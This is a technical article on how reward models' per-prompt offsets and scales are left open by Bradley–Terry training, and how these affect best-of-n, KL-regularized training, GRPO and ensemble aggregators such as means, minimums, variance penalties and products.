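# Putting reward models on a common offset and scale before combining them

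## What a reward model's score fixes and what it leaves open

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a language model's response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Most reward models are themselves language models with an extra layer that outputs the score. Developers use the scores to train another language model by reinforcement learning, or to choose among several of its responses.

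Some developers train several copies of a reward model and pool their scores, hoping that the copies make different mistakes. Others use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and want responses that do well on both. Both groups have to combine the scores into one number, and whether that makes sense depends on what the scores mean. Two reward models can rank the responses to every prompt identically and still differ in the constant they add to all the scores for a prompt (the *offset*) and in how far apart they place those scores (the *scale*).

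### From comparisons to scores

Raters find it hard to put a number on an answer and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Most reward models therefore learn from preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a rater preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

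$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts $r$ to maximize the likelihood of the observed choices, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and its classic use is ranking sports teams, which each play many matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that reward-model data has far fewer comparisons per item. A public chatbot contest compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, whereas a response in reward-model data normally appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses therefore come with about $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N \log N$. The method still works because a neural network computes each score from the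 text, so a comparison between two responses also shifts the scores of similar responses.

### The offset is not in the data

Take any reward model $r$ and any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then for every preference pair

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + C(x) - r(x,y^-) - C(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-),$$

so $r'$ and $r$ give every observed choice the same probability, and the likelihood of the whole dataset is the same for both.

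$C$ can be any function of the prompt. It could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 40 from every answer about tax law, and more comparisons between answers to the same prompt would not reveal it. Comparisons between answers to *different* prompts would, because the likelihood would then depend on $C(x) - C(x')$, leaving only one constant free for the entire model. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons, but the usual practice is to compare answers to the same prompt. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a raw score is not an absolute utility, because its zero is arbitrary for each prompt.

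*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates how much released models use this freedom by measuring the share of variance in their scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was about zero for the human ratings of the same responses, so a large part of the variation in the models' scores reflects differences between prompts that the raters did not report.

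A released model's offset seems to mix real information about how good the answers to a prompt are with an arbitrary part. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where the human ratings do differ between prompts (a share of 0.26), the models' average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. The Bradley–Terry likelihood cannot separate this information from the arbitrary part.

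Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. Their regression loss compares each score with a target, so adding $C(x)$ changes the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) concludes that one can combine such models without adjustment. The training data do determine the offsets, but the offsets may still be wrong on new prompts. In *Poolwise*, three of the six models had trained on single-response ratings, and their between-prompt shares (0.34, 0.51 and 0.57) overlap with those of the three that had trained on comparisons (0.45, 0.53 and 0.64).

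### Scale is fixed, on an assumption

Multiplying all scores by a constant is a different kind of change, because it does alter the likelihood. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score difference gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)},$$

which is the log-odds that a rater prefers $y_1$. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Double every score and a predicted 73% turns into 88%. If raters in fact split 73 to 27, the doubled model fits worse. Given enough data, then, the comparisons settle the scale.

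Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a set of assumptions: every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two responses and picks the larger total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead.) If the logistic distribution has spread $b$, the probability of preferring $y_1$ is $\sigma((u_1-u_2)/b)$ for utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. The fitted scores therefore express utility in units of $b$, which is the amount by which the raters disagree. If the raters were half as noisy, the scores for the same responses would be twice as far apart.

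The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model reproduces the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which the developers sampled the responses. Two teams could use the same prompts and raters but sample responses from different language models, and get different score gaps even with unlimited data. With limited data, the scale can also depend on when training stops, because once a network orders all its training pairs correctly, it can raise the likelihood further just by widening the gaps.

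### Why a single model hides the problem

People haven't worried much about these differences because the common ways of using a single reward model either cancel them or compensate for them through a tuning parameter.

**Best-of-$n$** is the simplest. The developer samples $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Adding $C(x)$ to all $n$ scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which response scores highest. The scale also doesn't affect how far best-of-$n$ moves from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for any reward model, or about 1.84 for $n = 16$.

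**KL-regularized training** changes the language model itself. Call the model's distribution over responses its policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the policy before training $\pi_0$. The objective is high expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

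The constant $\gamma > 0$ sets the price of moving. To find the optimum for one prompt, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one. This gives $r(x,y) - \gamma\big(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1\big) + \lambda = 0$, so the log-ratio equals $r(x,y)/\gamma$ plus something that does not depend on $y$. Hence

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\gamma}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\gamma}\right).$$

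An offset $C(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\gamma}$, so it cancels. The offset also cannot favour one policy over another because its expected value over responses is $C(x)$ for every policy. This second argument doesn't need the formula, so it also applies to a network too small to represent the exact optimum.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. Writing the reward in terms of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives $r(x,y) = \gamma \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log Z(x)$. The last term is intractable, but it is an offset, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry likelihood. One can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

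Scale does not cancel here. It trades against $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ a gap of 2 between two responses multiplies their relative probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$; double the scores and the factor becomes about 55. But doubling $\gamma$ as well restores the original policy exactly, and developers normally try several values of $\gamma$ anyway. They would find a good policy with either version of the reward model and probably never learn that the scales differed. (If the scale varied from prompt to prompt, no single $\gamma$ could make up for it, and training would push harder on some prompts than on others.)

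**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. Like other policy-gradient methods it samples responses and then makes each of them more or less likely in proportion to a number, the advantage. Older methods trained a second network to predict the reward one should expect for a prompt, and used that prediction as a baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and lets the group supply the baseline. *RM-R1* (2025), a later paper on reward models that reason, writes the advantage of response $i$ as

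$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Adding an offset to every score raises $r_i$ and the group mean equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO's advantage stays the same. Changing the scale doesn't affect the advantage either, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 51, 52 and 53, or 10, 20 and 30. The scores therefore affect the size of an update only through their relative spacing within a group, although *DeepSeekMath* presents it as a merit of GRPO that the size of an update follows the size of the reward model's score. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 also give −1.22, 0 and 1.22, even though they are nearly equal. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces some of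 GRPO's statistical biases to dividing by the standard deviation, and notes that the advantage is formally 0/0 when all scores in a group are equal.

| Use of a single reward model | Add $C(x)$ to all scores | Multiply all scores by $a > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry likelihood | no change | changes |
| Accuracy on same-prompt pairs | no change | no change |
| Best-of-n choice | no change | no change |
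| KL-regularized optimum | no change | same as dividing $\gamma$ by $a$ |
| GRPO advantage | no change | no change |
| Filtering responses pooled across prompts | changes | no change |

Rafailov and colleagues observe that the per-prompt offset doesn't change the optimum but can still make learning unstable, because the gradient estimates can have high variance without a baseline to remove it. Their examples of a baseline are a learned value function and the score of a human-written answer. GRPO's group mean also removes the offset.

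Benchmarks do not reveal offsets either. The standard ones, such as RewardBench, check whether a model scores the better response to a prompt above a worse response to the same prompt. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski stress, two models that differ only in $C(x)$ get identical results on any test of this kind. The one everyday use where offsets matter is data filtering, where a developer pools the responses to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring fraction, because $C(x)$ moves all the responses to a prompt up or down the ranking together.

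### Several models at once

Developers combine reward models for two distinct reasons. One is to build an *ensemble*, a set of reward models meant to estimate the same quality. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, fine-tuned each of them five times on the same comparisons, and built ensembles of five from the results. Across the 25 models of a given size, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on their two preference datasets. Models with such similar accuracy can still have any offsets, and Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training loss to constrain the offsets before taking medians across models.

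*Objectives* are different qualities, each with its own reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons. They wanted responses that were both helpful and harmless.

All members of an ensemble estimate the same log-odds, so if one scores two responses 1 apart and another scores them 3 apart, at least one is wrong. If the second model's gaps are three times as wide on every pair, shrinking them seems to correct the error.

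Reward models for two different objectives do not estimate a common quantity. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe, and the sampled answers span 4 points of helpfulness and 0.1 points of harmlessness. The narrow harmlessness range reflects the fact that none of the recipes is dangerous. Stretching both rewards to the same spread would give a trivial difference in harmlessness as much weight as a large one in helpfulness. Leaving the scales alone also sets a relative weight that nobody chose, because each reward is measured in units of its own raters' disagreement. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether two models share an objective. Models that learned "helpfulness" from different groups of raters may be estimating slightly different things, and then it is unclear how much of the difference in scale to remove.

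With a single reward model, best-of-$n$ picks the same response whatever the model's offset and scale. When several models are combined, whether as an ensemble or to cover different objectives, arbitrary differences in offset or scale can change which response is picked. A minimum across models depends on where each model's zero lies, and a sum gives more influence to models whose scores are more spread out. Removing these differences requires choosing a common zero and unit, which the comparisons used to train the models do not determine, and the choice may also discard real information.

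## How averages, minimums and penalties respond to offsets and scales

An aggregator combines the scores that several reward models give a response into one number. If model $i$ outputs $a_i\, r_i(x,y) + C_i(x)$ instead of $r_i(x,y)$, with $a_i > 0$, it still ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order. Whether the combined ranking also stays the same depends on the aggregator.

Two reward models score three responses, a, b and c, to the same prompt. Model 1 gives them 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and model 2 gives them −1.5, 0.5 and 1. Each model's top response is the other model's worst, while b does fairly well under both. The table shows the combined scores of a, b and c when model 2's scores shift or stretch and model 1's stay fixed. Bold marks the response that best-of-$n$ would keep.

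| Change to model 2 | Model 2's scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.25, **0.5**, −0.25 | −1.5, **0.5**, −1.5 |
| add 4 | 2.5, 4.5, 5 | 1.75, **2.5**, 1.75 | **1**, 0.5, −1.5 |
| subtract 4 | −5.5, −3.5, −3 | −2.25, **−1.5**, −2.25 | −5.5, −3.5, **−3** |
| multiply by 5 | −7.5, 2.5, 5 | −3.25, 1.5, **1.75** | −7.5, **0.5**, −1.5 |

### Means and weighted sums

For weights $w_i$, the weighted sum of the changed scores is

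$$\sum_i w_i\big(a_i r_i(x,y) + C_i(x)\big) = \sum_i w_i a_i\, r_i(x,y) + \sum_i w_i C_i(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is an offset of the combined reward. It does not affect best-of-$n$, KL-regularized training or GRPO, for the same reasons that a single model's offset does not. The mean is the case $w_i = 1/k$ for $k$ models, and it picks b in the first three rows of the table.

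The factors $a_i$ do not drop out, because they multiply the weights. If a developer gives two models equal weight but one model's scores are five times as spread out as they should be, the effective weights are 5 to 1. In the example, model 1 scores b 2 points above c and model 2 scores c 0.5 points above b, so c wins once model 2's factor exceeds 4. If the factor falls below 1/4, a wins. When the opposing gaps are closer in size, a much smaller difference in scale would change the winner.

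*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which combines reward models to train image-inpainting systems, calls inconsistent reward distributions a core difficulty of using several rewards. It calibrates the scores before averaging them, then revises the calibration because the first version left the models' scores with different variances. It also tries unequal weights, setting each reward model's weight to its score in a GPT-4 evaluation. These weights reflect the models' quality only if the scores being combined share a scale.

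The mean gives limited protection against a faulty model. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points, and a policy can learn to exploit that. This is the usual reason for trying a more cautious way to combine the scores.

### The minimum and the median

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar et al. (2024) compare the mean with two cautious aggregators. One is the minimum, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$, which they call worst-case optimization. Overoptimization occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. They argue that training against the minimum will not lead to this if at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward.

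The argument assumes that all the models and the true reward have the same zero, without which "overestimate" has no clear meaning. If model 2's scores are shifted up by 4 points, they exceed model 1's for all three responses, so the minimum always equals model 1's score and picks a. If they are shifted down by 4 points, the minimum always equals model 2's score and picks c. In both cases the ensemble uses only one model's scores, and that model's errors pass into the minimum uncorrected.

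A smaller offset can also change the choice. The minimum switches from b to a when the offset passes 2. Model 1 outscores the original model 2 by at most 2.5, so from an offset of 2.5 onwards the minimum equals model 1's score on every response. Since $C_i(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt, the minimum may also equal one model's score on cooking questions and the other's on tax law.

Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons, which do not determine the models' offsets, and they do not describe centering or rescaling the scores before combining them. Taking the minimum still worked well in their experiments, possibly because the models had similar offsets. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the initialization of the output layer and the order of the data.

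*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) corrects for offsets before taking a minimum. The method splits the comparisons into subsets and trains one policy $\pi_\ell$ on each by a variant of Direct Preference Optimization. The log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ then serves as a reward, with a different offset for each policy, so the method subtracts that policy's average log-ratio over the responses to the same prompt in the other subsets.

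In the example, the same correction subtracts each model's average over a, b and c from its shifted scores. This restores the original scores, because they average 0, and the minimum picks b again. The formula only works for prompts that appear in the other subsets, since otherwise there is nothing to average.

Rescaling can change which response has the highest minimum, but multiplying model 2's scores by 5 did not, because b is the only response that both models score above zero. Multiplying each model's scores by any positive factor leaves their signs unchanged, so the minimum for b stays positive and the minimums for the other two responses stay negative.

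This protection depends on where zero lies. In the second row of the table, model 2's scores are 2.5, 4.5 and 5, and a has the highest minimum. Multiplying those scores by 0.1 changes the minimums to 0.25, 0.45 and −1.5, so b wins instead.

Centering doesn't remove the dependence on scale either. Suppose model 1 gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and −3, and model 2 gives them 2, 1 and −3. Each model's scores average 0, and taking the minimum across models ties the first two responses at 1. Doubling model 2's scores makes the second response win, and halving them makes the first one win.

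The **median** of two scores is their mean, so the two aggregators can differ only with three or more models. Suppose we add a model 3 that scores a, b and c at 0, 0.8 and −0.8. The medians of the original scores are 0, 0.5 and −0.8, and b wins. Adding 10 to model 2's scores makes them the highest for every response, so the median becomes the larger of the other two scores (1, 0.8 and −0.8), and a wins.

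The median limits the damage from one badly shifted model, since adding 1,000 to its scores would have had the same effect as adding 10. It gives no such protection when all the offsets differ. If we add 10 to model 1's scores and subtract 10 from model 3's, the median equals model 2's score for every response, so c has the highest median. Eisenstein and colleagues call order statistics such as the median and the minimum "meaningless" when the models have different offsets.

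The median also depends on scale when one model's scores stretch, because stretching can change which score lies in the middle.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

Another cautious approach is to start from the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation of the models' scores. For two models this is a familiar rule in disguise. If the scores are $u \geq v$, each lies $(u-v)/2$ from the mean, so the population standard deviation (which divides the sum of squares by $k$) is $(u-v)/2$, and

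$$\frac{u+v}{2} - \frac{u-v}{2} = v = \min(u,v).$$

Everything in the table's last column therefore applies to this penalty as well.

The choice of formula for the standard deviation matters in small ensembles. The sample standard deviation divides by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which makes it $\sqrt{2}$ times as large for two models. The mean minus one sample standard deviation is then about $1.21\,v - 0.21\,u$, where $u$ is the higher score and $v$ the lower, so raising the higher score lowers the combined score, which never happens with the minimum.

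With more models, the same thing can happen under the population formula too. Let $\bar r$ be the mean and $s$ the standard deviation across the $k$ models for one response. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i}\,(\bar r - s) = \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}\right),$$

which is the weight that model $i$ has at that point. A model that lies more than one standard deviation above the others' average has a negative weight, strictly speaking when it exceeds $\bar r$ by more than $s$.

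Suppose that one model in an ensemble of five has a far higher offset than the other four. It lies 2 standard deviations above the mean on every response, while the others lie half a standard deviation below it. The shifted model then gets a weight of −0.2, and the others get 0.3 each. Raising the shifted model's score therefore lowers the combined score, although that model may be as accurate as the rest. If its offset is far lower instead, it gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.1 each. These weights are the limits for very large offsets, so the distortion is bounded.

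Multiplying all the models' scores by the same factor multiplies their mean and standard deviation by that factor, so the choice stays the same. Rescaling only one model's scores can change the choice, as it can with the minimum.

### Subtracting the variance

The second cautious aggregator in Coste and colleagues, uncertainty-weighted optimization, instead subtracts the variance multiplied by an adjustable coefficient $\lambda$, such as 0.5 or 0.1. This penalty responds differently to offsets because it squares the disagreement.

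Take two models, and let model 2 carry an extra offset $C$. The population variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the combined score is

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + C}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{4}\,(r_1 - r_2 - C)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives $(r_1 - r_2)^2 - 2C(r_1 - r_2) + C^2$. The middle term is linear in the scores, so it joins the mean:

$$\frac{1 + \lambda C}{2}\, r_1 + \frac{1 - \lambda C}{2}\, r_2 - \frac{\lambda}{4}\,(r_1 - r_2)^2 + \frac{C}{2} - \frac{\lambda C^2}{4}.$$

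The last two terms are the same for every response, so they drop out. The squared term is the penalty the developer wanted, because it measures disagreement with the offset removed. But the linear weights are no longer equal. Model 2's linear weight is zero at $\lambda C = 1$ and negative above that, so the linear part then lowers the combined score of responses that model 2 scores highly. Unlike the weights under a standard-deviation penalty, these weights grow in magnitude without limit as $C$ grows.

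With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an offset of $C = 4$, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The combined scores of a, b and c are 1.47, 0.5 and −3.53, so a wins. Without the offset, the scores are −1.03, 0.5 and −1.03, so b wins. With $C = -4$, the weights swap and c wins.

The general case for $k$ models is similar. Write $\mathrm{Var}_i$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ for the population variance and covariance across the models. Then

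$$\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i + C_i) = \mathrm{Var}_i(r_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(C_i, r_i) + \mathrm{Var}_i(C_i).$$

The variance of the offsets, $\mathrm{Var}_i(C_i)$, is constant for a prompt, so it doesn't change how responses rank. The covariance does, because it penalizes responses that score well under the models with high offsets. Model $i$ gets weight $\frac{1}{k}\big(1 - 2\lambda(C_i - \bar C)\big)$, where $\bar C$ is the average offset. If only one of five models has an offset $C$, its weight is negative when $C$ is above 1.25 for $\lambda = 0.5$, or above 6.25 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

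The variance penalty also depends on the scale that all the models share. Variance is in squared units of the score, so doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, which has the same effect on the choice as doubling $\lambda$. So a value of $\lambda$ that works for one ensemble can't be carried over to another without checking the scale. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), which applies both standard-deviation and variance penalties to a reward model's own uncertainty estimate, describes the variance penalty as stronger for very uncertain responses. With equal coefficients, though, the variance penalty is larger only when the standard deviation is above 1, which depends on the unit of the scores.

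### One formula for the cautious rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty belong to one family, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, and imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one but pays a price for departing from it. For an ensemble of $k$ models, the resulting reward is

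$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as it shrinks towards zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. The first two terms of the expansion of $\tilde r$ in powers of $1/\beta$ are the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, which is exact if the uncertainty is Gaussian. By default, $\beta$ equals the coefficient of the KL penalty. Doubling all the scores and the KL coefficient together then exactly doubles the penalized reward, which also solves the problem of the shared scale.

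Hahami and colleagues don't discuss offsets, but their effect follows from the formula. Model $i$'s weight is $e^{-r_i/\beta}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all models, so adding an offset $C$ to its rewards multiplies the ratio of its weight to any other model's by $e^{-C/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and an offset of 4, that factor is about 0.018. In the example, $\tilde r$ is then 1.49 for a, 1.18 for b and −0.81 for c, so a scores highest. Offsets barely affect the rule when $\beta$ is large compared with them, but they affect it as much as they affect the minimum when $\beta$ is small.

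Its weights are never negative, however, so the variance penalty behaves worse under a large offset. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance penalty can give a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no distribution over those scores could have as its mean. With the offset of 4 and the matching $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the variance penalty gives response c a value of −3.53, although its two scores are −1.5 and 5.

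They divide by $k-1$ when computing the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues divide by $k$. For the same $\lambda$, dividing by $k-1$ makes the penalty for disagreement twice as large in an ensemble of two and 25% larger in an ensemble of five.

### How much disagreement comes from offsets

All the penalties treat disagreement between raw scores as a sign that a response is risky. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of this disagreement remains in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. They trained ten score outputs on one shared language model, using about 50,000 preference pairs, and applied them to the four parts of RewardBench. For each prompt, they computed the variance across the ten outputs, first of the accepted response's score and then of that score minus the rejected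 response's score, where any constant offset cancels.

| RewardBench part | Mean variance of the raw score | Mean variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The variance of the difference is far below the value expected if the ten outputs made independent errors of equal size on the two responses, which is about twice the variance of a single score. If each raw score is an offset plus an independent error, with errors of the same size for both responses, the figures imply that offsets account for about 72% of the raw variance on Chat, 86% on Safety, 92% on Chat-Hard and 99% on Reasoning.

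These shares probably overestimate the offset in the strict sense. If the two responses in a pair are very similar, outputs that share a language model will make similar errors on both. The calculation counts those errors as offset, even though they might not occur on a very different third response. Still, much of what a penalty on raw scores measures has little to do with which response is better.

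The spread is also large enough to change how the variance penalty weights the models. A variance of 4.71 is a standard deviation of about 2.2. A model whose offset is that far above the ensemble's average gets a negative linear weight when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 56% of its normal weight when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Banerjee and colleagues propose dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it. They center the ensemble's mean score within each prompt, then divide by the variance of the raw scores for that response. Centering cancels any offset in the mean, but differences between the models' offsets still affect the variance. If those differences account for most of the variance, it is almost the same for every response to a prompt. The method is then close to using the centered mean, with smaller rewards on prompts where the offsets are more spread out.

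### Products

Multiplying scores, unlike adding them, makes the choice depend on each model's offset but not its scale. Multiplying one model's scores by a positive factor multiplies every product by that factor, so the choice stays the same. In the example, the products for a, b and c are −1.5, 0.25 and −1.5, and b still has the highest product when model 2's scores are multiplied by 5.

Offsets do change the choice. Adding $C$ to model 2's score adds $C$ times model 1's score to the product, because $r_1 (r_2 + C) = r_1 r_2 + C r_1$. With $C = 4$ the products are 2.5, 2.25 and −7.5, and a wins. With $C = -4$ they are −5.5, −1.75 and 4.5, and c wins, even though both models now give c a negative score. A large negative offset on one model thus makes the product highest for whatever the other model scores lowest.

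Products make more sense for quantities that have a natural zero and cannot be negative, such as the probabilities that a response meets two separate requirements. The logarithm of such a product is the sum of the probabilities' logarithms, which is the idea behind adding rewards after a log-sigmoid transformation.

### Thresholds and batches that mix prompts

A developer may also require each model's score to reach a threshold, such as accepting a response only if both models score it at 0 or above. Under that rule, only b passes in the example. Adding 4 to model 2's scores would let a pass too, while subtracting 4 would make every response fail.

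Changing the scale has no effect at a threshold of 0, because the signs stay the same, but it does at any other threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, b passes under the original scores but fails if model 2's scores are halved.

When a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from a pool covering many prompts, the lowest score kept acts as a threshold. Offsets that differ between prompts then change how many responses each prompt contributes, but the ones kept are still that prompt's highest-scoring responses.

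Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting a per-prompt value from the scores. Between 23% and 50% of the 454 selected responses changed, depending on the reward model, even though the ranking within each prompt stayed the same.

Averaging several models does not prevent this. Offsets cancel in the mean only when comparing responses to the same prompt. For the pool, the average offset $\bar C(x)$ matters as much as a single model's offset would. If the models' offsets are independent and equally spread out, averaging $k$ models divides the spread by $\sqrt{k}$.

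The same problem can get into training without anyone setting a threshold. Suppose the training code standardizes the combined scores over a whole batch, subtracting the batch mean $\mu$ and dividing by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m(x,y)$ for the mean score without offsets, each response gets

$$\frac{m(x,y) + \bar C(x) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting $\mu$ removes only the part of the offset that all prompts share. Differences in offset between prompts remain and increase $\sigma$.

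Suppose a batch has two prompts, each with three responses scored as in the example, except that model 2 adds 4 points to every response to the second prompt. The scores averaged across models are −0.25, 0.5 and −0.25 for the first prompt and 1.75, 2.5 and 1.75 for the second. Standardizing all six together gives −1.18, −0.47 and −1.18 for the first prompt and 0.71, 1.41 and 0.71 for the second. The best response to the first prompt gets a negative value, while even the worst responses to the second get positive values. Without the offset, both prompts would have had −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71.

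If the standardized scores go directly into the policy update, the remaining offsets add noise. In this batch, training discourages the best response to the first prompt and encourages poor responses to the second. The noise averages out over many samples.

The change in $\sigma$ does not average out. The offset shrinks the gap between b and the other two responses from 2.12 to 0.71, so the reward is a third as strong. With the coefficient $\gamma$ of the KL penalty unchanged, this is equivalent to tripling $\gamma$. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline *before* computing the batch standard deviation avoids both effects, and so does standardizing within each group, as in GRPO.

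### Sensitivity of each aggregator

The table below shows whether a change in offset or scale can alter the choice among responses to a single prompt. Scale factors are positive, and changes to "one model" leave the others unchanged. Social choice theorists use much the same test to classify rules for combining people's utilities.

| Aggregator | Offset on one model | Same offset on all models | Factor on one model | Same factor on all models |
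|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or weighted sum | no | no | yes, multiplies its weight | no |
| Minimum | yes | no | yes, in some cases | no |
| Median of three or more | yes | no | yes, in some cases | no |
| Mean minus standard deviation | yes | no | yes, in some cases | no |
| Mean minus $\lambda$ times variance | yes, shifts the linear weights | no | yes | yes, same as multiplying $\lambda$ by the factor |
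| Threshold on each model | yes | yes | only if the threshold is not 0 | only if the threshold is not 0 |
| Product | yes | yes | no | no |

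## Ways to remove the per-prompt offset

A minimum across reward models only makes sense if their scores share a zero, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not supply one. A developer can supply it during training, by adding a term to the loss. The alternative is to compute a number $b_i(x)$ for each model and prompt afterwards and use the centered score

$$\tilde r_i(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - b_i(x).$$

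Subtracting a baseline $b_i(x)$ from reward model $i$'s scores for prompt $x$ removes an arbitrary offset completely if adding $C(x)$ to all of those scores also adds $C(x)$ to $b_i(x)$. The mean score of a set of responses, their median score, and the score of any single response all meet this condition. But they put zero at different points on the model's scale, so taking the minimum across reward models can select a different response depending on which baseline is used.

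### Penalizing the sum of each training pair

The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between the two scores in a preference pair. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term that depends on their sum. Written as a loss to minimize, with $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2\Big].$$

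Eisenstein and colleagues write the formula with a different sign. They maximize a log-likelihood and add the squared sum, with a small positive $\eta$. As written, this objective has no maximum, because adding an ever larger constant to both scores increases it without limit. They describe the term as pulling the sum towards zero, so the plus sign is almost certainly a slip, and anyone maximizing the likelihood should subtract the term.

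TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offers the same penalty. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Reward Modeling*, training minimizes the squared sum along with the main loss, so the penalty has the right sign. The option is off by default, and the recommended coefficient is 0.01.

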